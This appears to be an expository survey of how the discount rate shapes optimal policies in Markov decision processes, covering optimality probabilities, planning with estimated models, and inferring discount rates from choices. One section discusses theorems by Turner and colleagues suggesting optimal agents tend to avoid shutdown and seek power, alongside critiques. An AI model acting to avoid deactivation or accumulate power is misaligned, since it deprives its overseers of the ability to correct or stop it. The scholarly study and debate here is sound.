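The worst cases may also depend on an exact choice of rewards. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, study deterministic two-player games in which an adversary chooses the rewards and independent random noise then changes them slightly. Their algorithms use policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to better actions, and restart it when necessary. For both discounted and average reward, the expected running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in measures of how concentrated and how spread out the noise is. This result does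 not extend to games with random transitions, because policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on them even with such noise and only one player, according to a 2023 proof they cite.

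## What share of reward functions favours each action

The same policies are uniquely optimal for some reward on states at every γ between 0 and 1, but the share of reward functions that favour each policy changes with γ. Suppose the rewards at the country's three levels are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Only five of the 27 policies can be uniquely optimal, and their chances of being optimal have these limits:

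| At High | At Medium | At Low | Probability as γ → 0 | Probability as γ → 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heavy | heavy | heavy | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| light | moderate | heavy | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| light | light | light | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| heavy | heavy | light | 1/6 | 0 |
| heavy | light | light | 1/6 | 0 |

A very impatient country looks only at next year's reward, so the order of the three rewards determines its policy. All six orders are equally likely, and two of them put Medium first. A very patient country settles at the level with the highest reward, which is equally likely to be any of the three.

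### Optimality probability

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a share of them has a meaning only relative to a probability distribution D over rewards. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of action a in state s as

P(s,a,γ) = Pr[some policy in Π*(R,γ) takes a in s], with R drawn from D.

If two actions tie, both count as optimal, so the actions' probabilities of being optimal can add up to more than 1. The distribution D over reward functions can describe an observer's uncertainty about an agent's goal, or it can put all its weight on one reward function.

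The same definition applies to state-visitation profiles. If D is uniform over some range of rewards, every non-dominated profile has a positive probability of being optimal at every γ between 0 and 1, because a profile that is uniquely optimal for one reward function is also uniquely optimal for all sufficiently similar ones.

Turner and colleagues define the optimality probabilities at γ = 0 and γ = 1 using the limits of Π*(R,γ), and prove that the probabilities at intermediate rates converge to these values. This needs a proof because there may be no single rate above which the set of optimal policies stays constant for every reward function. Let δ(γ) be the probability that a random reward function has a change point between γ and 1. Each reward function has finitely many change points, so δ(γ) falls to 0 as γ rises to 1. Only reward functions with a change point in that interval can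 make P(s,a,γ) differ from its value at 1, so the difference is at most δ(γ). The argument for γ near 0 is similar.

### One end state or several

Suppose an agent at s can go left to an absorbing state ℓ, meaning a state it can never leave, or right to a hub h. From the hub it chooses one of n absorbing states. All rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Let M be the highest reward among the n states behind the hub. On arrival, left is worth R(ℓ)/(1−γ) and right is worth R(h) + γM/(1−γ). Multiplying both by 1−γ shows that right is better when

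R(ℓ) < (1−γ)R(h) + γM.

The right side is always between 0 and 1, and a uniform draw falls below a given number in that range with a probability equal to the number. The probability that right is optimal is therefore the expected value of the right side. The mean of R(h) is 1/2, and the mean of the highest of n uniform draws is n/(n+1), so

P(s,right,γ) = (1−γ)/2 + γn/(n+1).

For n = 2 this is 1/2 + γ/6, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Other values of n give:

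| States behind the hub | γ → 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

At a fixed γ < 1, adding states behind the hub can raise the probability that moving to the hub is optimal, but only towards (1+γ)/2. The limit is below 1 because the agent still gives some weight to the reward at the hub itself, and a less patient agent gives it more.

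For n = 2, the probability that right is optimal rises steadily with γ, although for some reward functions the optimal action switches from right to left. The optimal action changes with γ when R(ℓ) lies between R(h) and M, which happens for a third of reward functions. As γ goes from 0 to 1, the optimal action switches from left to right for a quarter of all reward functions and from right to left for a twelfth, a net gain of 1/6 for right. For n = 1, it switches in each direction for a sixth of reward functions, so the probability stays at 1/2.

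The change points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because R(ℓ) is uniform between R(h) and M whenever it lies between them. For n = 2, δ(0.9) is therefore 1/30. The optimality probability at γ = 0.9 is only 1/60 below its limit, because some of the remaining switches cancel each other out.

### Other reward distributions

As γ approaches 1, the reward at the hub stops mattering and the agent goes to the absorbing state with the highest reward. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 absorbing states is equally likely to have the highest reward. The limit n/(n+1) therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution.

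At lower rates the shape does matter. Let n = 1, and make high rewards more common by setting Pr(R ≤ x) = x² for x between 0 and 1. The probability that right is optimal is then the expected value of ((1−γ)R(h) + γM)², which works out to

1/2 − γ(1−γ)/9.

The share favouring right falls to about 0.47 at γ = 1/2 and returns to 1/2 as γ approaches 0 or 1. If low rewards are more common instead, with x replaced by 1 − x, the minus sign in the formula becomes a plus and right's share exceeds 1/2 for γ between 0 and 1.

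If the rewards at different states have different distributions, either action can be optimal with probability 1. For example, if D assigns probability 1 to the reward function that is 1 at ℓ and 0 elsewhere, left is optimal at every γ, however many states lie behind the hub.

### What "most reward functions" means

To avoid relying on one distribution, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and permute its rewards among the states. They call the resulting collection of reward functions its orbit. They say one option is better than another for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour it as strictly favour the other. For distributions, they permute the states in the same way and compare optimality probabilities.

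Suppose an agent maximises average reward in the hub with n = 2. A reward function that assigns 1 to one of the five states and 0 to the others has an orbit with five members. Two favour right, one favours left, and two are ties because the reward is at s or h, which the agent leaves for good. If all five rewards are different, the orbit has 120 members, of which 80 favour right and 40 favour left.

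The general theorem for average reward concerns sets of long-run visit frequencies available from the same start. A set A wins or ties the vote against a set B under two conditions:

- A contains a copy of B. That is, swapping some pairs of states, while leaving the others alone, turns B into part of A.
- Any frequencies outside A and B that are uniquely best for some reward function involve none of the states in A or B.

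In the example, A consists of staying in either state behind the hub, B consists of staying at ℓ, and the swap exchanges ℓ with one of the states behind the hub. If a reward function favours B, swapping the rewards of these two states produces one that favours A. The second condition ensures that the swap does not alter the agent's other options. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at least as many favour A as favour B.

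This guarantees only that A is favoured by at least half of the reward functions that prefer one action to the other. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, guarantees larger shares by using several swaps. In one small environment from the first paper, avoiding a particular absorbing state was guaranteed to be optimal for at least half of each orbit, and the sequel raises this to three quarters. If there are n states behind the hub, ℓ can be swapped with each of them, so right is optimal under average reward for at least n/(n+1) of every orbit, counting ties.

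Turner and colleagues also give a version that holds for every discount rate, but it requires the swap to match whole profiles, including the states along the way. The hub example doesn't meet this requirement because the route to ℓ has no hub. If left also led through a hub to a single absorbing state, the share of reward functions favouring right would be at least as large as the share favouring left at every γ.

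The paper leaves open how the average-reward theorem relates to optimality at discount rates near 1, but a short argument connects them for continuous reward distributions. Two different sets of long-run frequencies have the same average reward with probability 0, so a Blackwell-optimal policy almost always ends up with the one best set. The optimality probabilities therefore approach those for average reward as the discount rate approaches 1.

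For reward functions with ties, however, more can favour left than right. If a corridor is added between the hub and its two absorbing states, there are six states, and so six reward functions that assign 0 to one state and 1 to the others. A discounting agent prefers left if the 0 is at the hub or in the corridor, prefers right if it is at ℓ, and is otherwise indifferent. Two of the six reward functions therefore favour left and one favours right at every γ between 0 and 1, however close to 1. Under average reward, a single 0 at the hub or in the corridor does not change the average, so one reward function favours right and none favours left.

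### The application to shutdown

Turner and colleagues developed these results to examine a claim about artificial intelligence called the instrumental convergence thesis, which they quote from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to this thesis, some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in operation is a common example.

The paper models shutdown as an absorbing state, which an agent cannot leave once it enters. If the agent could also stay forever in at least one other state, the theorem implies that most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere other than shutdown, and therefore to avoid entering it. In Pac-Man, for instance, death leads to one final screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible long-run outcomes. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive,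 although few of them resemble the real score.

Turner and colleagues conclude that average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is near 1. They caution that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent AI systems will seek power.

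Their measure of power is the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from a state:

power(s,γ) = (1−γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

With uniform rewards, power is n/(n+1) at the hub and 1/2 at ℓ, at every γ. But a move towards more power is not always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. At γ = 1, the move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, because the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

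### Which reward functions are likely

Counting permutations gives every reward function in an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. However, they add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that permuted rewards reveal little about what a particular agent will do. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but it doesn't make the person more likely to commit one. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an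 intelligent agent that learned its values in a reasonably well-chosen environment.

This objection is convincing when we know something about how the agent acquired its goals. Turner and colleagues offer the count as a guide to an arbitrary reward function when no prior information is available. Their model doesn't include a training process, so it can't be used to determine how far training narrows the range of likely goals.

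The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, engineers can make agents harmless by giving them a Dreamland, but that if agents would regard all of Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

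In the hub example, if left leads to a choice of m absorbing states instead of one, the probability that right is optimal approaches n/(n+m) as γ rises to 1. If those m states must all have the same reward, the limit is n/(n+1) again. A defender of the shutdown argument can therefore reply that the differences between the states of Dreamland are relevant to few goals, whereas an active agent can affect many things that are relevant to goals. That reply is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about likely goals, not on the environment's symmetry alone.

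### Optimal and trained behaviour

The theorems describe optimal policies, which real learning programs rarely find. Turner and colleagues reply that reinforcement learning research aims to bring learned policies closer to the optimum, and they expect their main conclusions to also apply to learned policies.

The sequel replaces the assumption of optimality with the condition that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. For example, suppose an agent chooses among ℓ and two states behind the hub by a rule that depends only on their three rewards. It might pick the highest reward, the lowest, or one at random with better odds for higher rewards. Averaged over all permutations of the three rewards, each of these rules sends the agent right with probability 2/3, because two of the three states are on the right.

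An agent that must discover its options by trial and error may not follow such a rule. Turner and colleagues give an example with an enormous number of actions. Going left leads to a choice between two outcomes, and half of the actions lead to each. Going right leads to a choice among three outcomes, but two of these can each be reached by only one action. If rewards are drawn independently from one continuous distribution and γ is near 1, going right is optimal with probability 3/5. A learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly find both outcomes on the left and only one on the right. If it then chooses the best outcome it has found, it goes left with probability 2/3.

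A further difficulty is that a trained agent may not pursue reward at all. Another version of the paper assumes, in a footnote quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. The footnote adds that this is sometimes roughly true, as in chess with a reward for winning, and sometimes false. Turner later considered this assumption a serious mistake. On this view, reward strengthens some behaviours and weakens others during training, but the trained system need not end up trying to obtain reward.

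In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post presenting the theory. Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Turner adds that the sequel moved away from optimal policies and treated reward functions more realistically, but most recommends a different post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. The caveat leaves the mathematics intact but removes the most direct way to forecast the behaviour of trained systems from a count of reward functions.

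### From keeping options open to power over people

An agent that avoids shutdown need not try to control anyone. Thorstad points out that the case for catastrophe requires agents to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that this is a much stronger claim than that they prefer to keep options open. As Turner and colleagues define it, power-seeking also includes becoming better able to help people or save whales. They say that they do not yet understand formally whether, when or why power-seeking policies disempower other agents.

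Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to consider an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random. Rational choice still favours leaving less to chance, preserving one's present desires and keeping more choices available, which supports part of the convergence thesis. But as Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes a tendency to keep options open from a tendency to make them as secure as possible. Gallow finds that, without further assumptions about what agents want, there is no case for a dangerous kind of power-seeking.

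Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals, but adds that the claim may have limited predictive value because an agent's options cannot always be ranked.

In Turner and colleagues' model, which of two states has more power can depend on the discount rate γ. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that leads directly to a choice of two absorbing states has power 2/3, while a state that leads first to a hub and then to a choice of three absorbing states has power 1/2 + γ/4. The second state has less power than the first when γ is below 2/3 and more when γ is above it, so whether moving there counts as seeking power depends on γ.

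## When the reward is known and the transition probabilities are not

A planner often knows what it wants but has to estimate how the world responds to its actions. Which policies can turn out to be optimal then depends on the discount rate. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, fix a reward r(s,a) and collect every policy that is optimal under at least one choice of transition probabilities. They prove three things about this collection:

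1. At γ = 0 it contains exactly one policy, if every state has a single action with the highest immediate reward.
2. As γ rises towards 1, it never loses a policy.
3. At some γ below 1 it contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) policies, where |A| is the number of actions per state, if the best immediate reward is not the same in every state.

The number in the third claim is 1/|A|² of the |A|^|S| policies, or a quarter if there are two actions, although Jiang and colleagues describe it as almost all of them. A short derivation shows that the true number is often much closer to the total.

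Let L(s) be the immediate reward that a policy gives up in s compared with the best action there. Let M be the highest immediate reward that the policy collects in any state, and let m be the lowest of the states' best immediate rewards. The policy is optimal under some transition probabilities exactly when, in every state,

L(s) ≤ γ/(1−γ) · (M − m).

No state is worth more than M/(1−γ) under the policy. If the policy is optimal, the earlier lower limit on V* also applies, so no state is worth less than m/(1−γ). The future can therefore repay at most the right-hand side. To reach this maximum, let the policy's actions lead to the state where it collects M, and let all other actions lead to the state where the best reward is m. (In that second state, the policy's action should lead to the first one just often enough to make up for L.)

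For the country's net income, M is 8, 9 or 9.5, depending on the investment at High, and m is 1.5. If the effects of investment could be anything, the number of possible optimal policies would be:

| Discount rate | Policies in the collection |
| --- | --- |
| below 1/17 ≈ 0.059 | 1 |
| 1/17 to 1/16 ≈ 0.063 | 4 |
| 1/16 to 3/19 ≈ 0.158 | 8 |
| 3/19 to 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 13 |
| 1/6 to 3/16 ≈ 0.188 | 18 |
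| 3/16 and above | 27 |

The third claim guarantees only 3 policies here. If the reward depends only on the state, L(s) is always 0 and the collection contains every policy at every discount rate, so this question is interesting only when the reward also depends on the action.

### Why a higher rate never removes a policy

Suppose a policy is optimal at γ under transition probabilities p, and let γ′ be a higher rate. To make the same policy optimal at γ′, let the world follow p with probability γ/γ′ and otherwise jump to a state drawn from a fixed distribution ν, whatever the current state and action:

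p′(s′|s,a) = (γ/γ′)·p(s′|s,a) + (1 − γ/γ′)·ν(s′).

The Bellman equation at γ′ for the best values W is then

W(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) W(s′) ] + (γ′−γ) Σ ν(s′) W(s′).

The last term is the same number for every state and action. Substituting W = V* + k, where V* holds the best values in the original problem, solves the equation when

k = (γ′−γ)/(1−γ′) · Σ ν(s′) V*(s′).

The equation has only one solution, so every state's best value rises by k and the optimal actions stay the same. For example, light investment in every state is optimal for the country at γ = 0.1, with values of about 10.2, 5.8 and 1.7. The same policy is optimal at γ = 0.8 if the country falls to Low with probability 7/8 each year, whatever it invests, and all three values are then about 5.8 higher.

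Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Discount Regularization*, prove this equivalence for any fixed distribution. Jiang and colleagues use a different construction, in which the agent stays where it is with probability (1 − γ/γ′)/(1 − γ). This multiplies every policy's value by (1−γ)/(1−γ′) and so preserves the ranking of all policies, whereas random jumps can change the order of the suboptimal ones.

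The argument can't in general be reversed, because going from γ′ down to γ would require removing jumps that may not be there. The reversal works only to the extent that all states and actions share some common probability of moving to the same states.

This growth is compatible with the set staying constant when the reward varies. Larger later rewards can always make up for a lower γ, but when the rewards are fixed, changing the transition probabilities can at most send the agent to the best state instead of the worst. For each reward function, the set of policies that are optimal under some transition probabilities grows with γ. Jiang and colleagues note that the union of these sets over all reward functions contains every policy at every γ.

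### Planning with an estimated model

Jiang and colleagues use the size of the collection as a measure of overfitting. In ordinary machine learning, a program that chooses from too many candidate models may pick one that fits the noise in its data. They argue that a planner does the same when it estimates transition probabilities from a small sample, treats them as exact and chooses from too many policies. A lower γ leaves it fewer policies to choose from.

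Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which pays 0.5 immediately, and action B, which pays nothing. Each action then leads with probability 1/2 to a good state that pays 1 at every later step, and otherwise to a bad state that pays 0, so A is better by 0.5. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and has seen each action only twice. If B reached the good state once more than A did, an agent with γ = 0.99 estimates that B's future is worth 49.5 more, and chooses B. The chance that B did better in the sample is 5/16. An agent that plans with γ below 1/3 always chooses A, because even if B reached the good state both times and A never did, the estimated advantage of B's future would be less than 0.5. But if B really always led to the good state and A to the bad one, this agent would lose 98.5, measured with γ = 0.99.

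The bound that Jiang and colleagues prove has one term for each danger. Let γₑ be the true discount rate, by which the result will be judged, and γ the rate used for planning. Rewards are known and lie between 0 and R, and the planner has n observations of every state–action pair. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss from any starting state is at most

R·[1/(1−γₑ) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2R/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2|S||A|N/δ) / 2n ),

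where N is the size of the collection at γ. The first term is the cost of planning with the wrong rate, and it falls to 0 as γ rises to γₑ. The second is the cost of errors in the estimates. It rises with γ and shrinks as n grows, so more data favours a higher planning rate.

The size of the collection contributes only a little to this. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, increasing N from 1 to all 1,024 policies multiplies the second term by about 1.4, while raising γ from 0 to 0.9 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 100. The collection can also stop growing early. The country's collection is complete at γ = 3/16, so its size is no reason to prefer γ = 0.5 to γ = 0.9.

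The bound is also very loose. In the same example with γₑ = 0.99, the planner needs about 440 observations of each state-action pair before the bound is lowest at γ = 0.5, and about 11,000 before it is lowest at γ = 0.9. With 440 observations, the bound limits the loss to 99R, but no policy could lose more than 100R anyway. The bound helps explain why an intermediate γ may be best, but it is too loose to use for choosing one.

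Jiang and colleagues accept that counting policies is a weak measure. They prove a second bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the policies' estimated values can match random noise in the data. This bound doesn't require known rewards. The complexity rose with γ on average across 10,000 random environments, but they did not prove that it always does.

### The experiments with random environments

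To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 environments with 10 states and 2 actions. Each action could lead to five randomly chosen states, and average rewards were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each environment they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes: 5, 10, 20 or 50 sequences of ten random actions. They estimated rewards and transition probabilities from each data set, planned at eleven discount rates from 0 to 0.99, and evaluated the resulting policies in the true environment at γₑ = 0.99.

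In a typical environment, the loss fell and then rose as the planning rate increased. The best rate increased with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual environment, but the average stayed below about 0.65. The data sets averaged only 2.5 to 25 observations per pair, far fewer than the bound requires for such rates.

No single discount rate was best at every data size. Of three fixed rates, 0.3 had relatively large losses when data were plentiful, and 0.99 did when data were scarce. Cross-validation, which computes a policy from part of the data and checks it against the rest, came close to the best fixed rate at every size. Jiang and colleagues warn that such checks can be biased because a policy's value is not a linear function of the estimated transition probabilities.

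Another experiment used an accurate simulator of a problem too large to solve exactly. The planner, UCT, sampled possible futures from the current state, and the number of steps it looked ahead took the place of γ. An intermediate depth gave the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 100,000.

If the model is accurate, the only benefit of a short planning horizon is that it saves computation. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari identify features of the rewards and transitions that limit the loss from planning with a short horizon in an accurate model.

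### Errors in the values themselves

A lower γ can also reduce the error that comes from approximating values. Several years earlier, Petrik and Scherrer, in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, had found a large effect in Tetris, where the program knew the rules but could only approximate the value of each position. A line removed late in the game counts as much as an early one, so the natural rate is 1. The program removed about 4,000 lines per game when it planned with γ = 1, and just over 20,000 with γ between 0.84 and 0.88.

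Petrik and Scherrer also split the loss into a part due to the wrong discount rate and a part due to approximation. They found that the standard bounds on the second part grow faster near γ = 1 than the loss itself does, so these bounds don't fully explain the result. They suggest that Tetris is special because its rewards are sparse. Removing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, whereas the program makes an approximation error at every step, so a lower γ reduces the errors more than it distorts the rewards. However, in their example with a true rate of 0.99, this explanation predicts a gain only if the error is at least 0.4 of the largest possible value, which is close to the 0.5 that results from guessing half that value everywhere.

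Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, study temporal-difference learning, which repeatedly adjusts the estimated value of a state towards the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. They prove that lowering the rate from γₑ to γ produces exactly the same estimates as keeping γₑ and adding a penalty of

(γₑ−γ)/(2γ) · V(s)²

for each observed state, after rescaling the rewards and the size of the adjustments. The penalty keeps value estimates small, which limits the damage from chance errors. But a state that appears rarely in the data also incurs the penalty rarely, although its estimate is the least reliable.

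In tests on 1,000 random four-by-four grids, a lower γ helped most when there was little data, the data covered the states evenly, and the agent moved slowly between different parts of the grid. In simulated robot tasks, a γ of around 0.99 was best after 200,000 steps of experience, and lower values generally did better after fewer steps. Results varied widely between tasks, and Amit and colleagues recommend searching for the best γ for each one.

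### What a lower rate assumes about the world

The equivalence between a lower γ and random jumps also shows when lowering γ is a mistake. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proved the equivalence for jumps to a uniformly random state, and *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2023) extended it to jumps drawn from any fixed distribution ν. Planning at γ instead of γₑ gives the same policy as keeping γₑ and mixing ν into the estimated transition probabilities with weight 1 − γ/γₑ. The planner therefore acts as if different actions had more similar consequences than they do in the data.

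This mixing has the same effect as adding imaginary observations drawn from ν. For each state–action pair, their number is

(γₑ−γ)/γ × the number of real observations.

With γₑ = 0.99 and γ = 0.66, the planner adds one imaginary observation for every two real ones. A state-action pair with 100 observations gets 50 more, and a pair with 2 gets only 1. Both estimates move a third of the way towards ν, although the first hardly needs correcting. Adding the same number of imaginary observations to every pair avoids this.

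Rathnam and colleagues also derive a separate weight for each state-action pair, chosen to minimise the expected squared error of its transition probabilities. If an action leads to either of two states out of ten with equal probability, the best weight on a uniform ν is 0.2 after 5 observations and about 0.02 after 50. If the outcome is certain, the weight is 0. The formula requires the true probabilities, so the planner has to use estimates instead. An accurate model doesn't guarantee a good policy, since some errors affect decisions more than others.

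The 2024 paper compares these methods on 5,000 data sets for each of three small environments. When every pair has the same number of observations, as in the theorems of Jiang and colleagues, a lower γ and a uniform ν give identical policies. With uneven data, adding equal numbers of imaginary observations led to clearly lower losses than lowering γ in two of the environments and similar losses in the third. One of those two was the ten-state design of Jiang and colleagues. The separate weights came close to the best result without tuning.

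In one of these environments, River Swim, an agent can swim right against a current towards a large reward or drift left towards a small one. The two actions have opposite effects, so it is a poor initial assumption that they are alike. A planner that initially assumed one action leads left and the other right did better than both general methods.

The advantage was less clear elsewhere. In a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, a lower γ and a fixed number of imaginary observations performed about equally well, though both did much worse when their strength was badly chosen. Rathnam and colleagues found that their separate weights did worse than a single global setting in learning methods that estimate values without a model of the transitions.

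### Choosing how far ahead to plan

Better knowledge of the transitions, whether from more data or from related tasks, justifies a longer horizon. In *POMRL* (2022), giving more weight to a correct prior estimate raised the best discount rate for planning and lowered the loss, as did more observations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets each state's horizon according to how much model error accumulates around it, and reports more efficient learning. *AdaGamma* (2026) also varies the discount rate by state. These methods are not equivalent to the separate weights of Rathnam and colleagues, because when the weight varies between state-action pairs, the extra term in the Bellman equation is no longer constant and can change the optimal action.

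Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find that a shorter horizon may be especially useful when the agent can't observe the full state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports on agents trained to adjust a search algorithm while it runs. Higher discount rates helped them plan over long runs but made learning less stable and generally worsened the final results. Tessler and Mannor saw learning fail above γ = 0.99 on a simulated robot task. Their correction to the rewards raised the average score at 0.99 from about 3,200 to 3,400.

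Such a correction can also undo the protection against overfitting. If a planner computes the optimal values at γₑ from its estimated model and uses them to correct the rewards exactly, planning at a lower γ gives the same policy, with the same errors, as planning at γₑ.

A model's accuracy one step ahead is also not a reliable guide to how far ahead a planner can look. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of a neural network that predicts the effects of actions. Their one-step errors differed by a factor of up to seven. Planning with the more accurate versions worked better over short horizons, but over a longer one, planning with the two most accurate did worse than random actions because it overshot the goal. The versions also differed in how much of the past they used, and three versions are too few to tell which difference was responsible.

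## What observed choices reveal about the discount rate

An observer who knows the environment and sees an agent act optimally cannot work out the agent's discount rate from this behaviour alone, because for every rate between 0 and 1, some reward would make that behaviour optimal. For example, a country that invests heavily at every level could be patient or impatient.

An observer who knows the reward can learn more. If a country maximises its net income and invests heavily at High and Medium but moderately at Low, its γ must lie between 5/12 and 5/8, the change points on either side of that policy. The possible rates need not form a single interval. In the earlier example, path A gives rewards of 1, 0 and 6, and path B gives 0, 5 and 0. An agent that chooses A must have a γ of at most 1/3 or at least 1/2.

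### Choices that are partly random

Economists usually study people and firms whose choices vary even when their circumstances look the same. In their dynamic discrete choice models, each action's payoff includes a random term that the agent sees and the observer does not. In the standard version, called logit, the frequencies π(a|s) with which an agent in state s takes each action satisfy

ln [π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b),

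where Q(s,a) is the reward for a plus γ times the expected value of the next state, without the current random term. The frequencies therefore reveal how much better one action is than another, and not just which is best.

Choice frequencies still may not determine γ, even if the observer knows the rewards. At γ = 0.2, path A is worth 0.24 more than path B, so the agent takes A about 56 percent of the time. But the difference is also 0.24 at γ = 19/30 ≈ 0.63, so both rates produce the same frequencies.

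If the rewards are unknown, every rate fits. Let W(s) be the expected value of state s before the agent sees the random terms. In the logit model, Q(s,a) = W(s) + ln π(a|s), which gives

r(s,a) = ln π(a|s) + W(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) W(s′).

For any γ below 1 and any numbers W(s), this formula gives a reward that produces exactly the observed frequencies. As in the transfer result, changing the reward can offset any change in γ.

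Researchers often set the reward of one reference action to 0 in every state. This leaves exactly one possible W, and so one reward, for each γ, but it doesn't reveal which γ is correct. In *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models*, Abbring and Daljord (2020) trace this result to John Rust (1994) and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002). They add that researchers usually assume a plausible value of γ, such as 0.95.

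### A restriction that reveals the rate

Abbring and Daljord examine a common way around the problem: finding something that changes an agent's future payoffs but not its current ones. An agent that ignores the future will not respond to such a change. The assumption that current payoffs stay the same is called an exclusion restriction.

A simplified version of Rust's well-known study of bus engines shows how this works. Each year, a manager either keeps an engine, which then moves from low to medium to high mileage, or replaces it, which resets the mileage to low. Replacement costs the same at every mileage. Suppose an observer records these frequencies:

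| Mileage | Replaces | Keeps | Odds of keeping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| High | 50% | 50% | 1 |

Replacement has the same value at every mileage, so any difference in W between two mileages comes from the option of keeping the engine. The formula Q(s,a) = W(s) + ln π(a|s), applied to replacement, gives

W(medium) − W(high) = ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.916.

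A low-mileage engine that the manager keeps will have medium mileage next year, while a medium-mileage engine will have high mileage. Comparing the odds of keeping them gives

ln 9 − ln 4 ≈ 0.811 = [r(low) − r(medium)] + 0.916γ,

where r is this year's payoff from running the engine. If γ = 0, low-mileage engines must be cheaper to run by 0.811. If γ is higher, part of the difference in the odds comes from concern about next year, and the difference in running costs must be smaller. The frequencies alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

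Suppose the observer knows that engines cost the same to run at low and medium mileage. The bracket is then 0, and γ = 0.811/0.916 ≈ 0.885. If the manager replaced fewer than 1 in 11 low-mileage engines, the same equation would give a γ above 1, so some assumption of the model would have to be false.

The distinction matters for predicting how a manager will respond to news that high-mileage engines will cost more to run from next year. A manager with γ = 0 will treat medium-mileage engines as before, while one with γ = 0.885 will replace more of them now.

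### When one restriction is not enough

The bus example gives a linear equation for γ because replacement erases the effects of earlier choices. In general, Abbring and Daljord show that an exclusion restriction gives an equation in γ alone, which may have several solutions. In one of their examples, with three states and two actions, both γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 explain the same choice frequencies. An agent may respond only slightly to a future difference because it cares little about the future, or because it is patient and the difference is small.

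Abbring and Daljord prove that only finitely many discount rates below any fixed rate under 1 are solutions, provided that the two log odds being compared differ or that a related condition on the next period's values holds. If taking the reference action for ρ periods erases the effects of the current choice, there are at most ρ solutions. Magnac and Thesmar had proposed a different restriction that always gives a linear equation. Abbring and Daljord consider it hard to justify in practice because it concerns the value of a particular sequence of choices, including its future consequences.

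The equation can have a single solution even when effects fade slowly. In another of their examples, a woman decides each period whether to work. Working tends to increase her experience, and not working tends to reduce it. Novices and learners receive the same payoff from working, and experienced workers receive more. Learners work more often than novices, 56 percent of the time compared with 44 percent, because they are closer to the higher payoff and have experience to lose. The equation's only solution is γ = 0.80, the rate used to generate the data.

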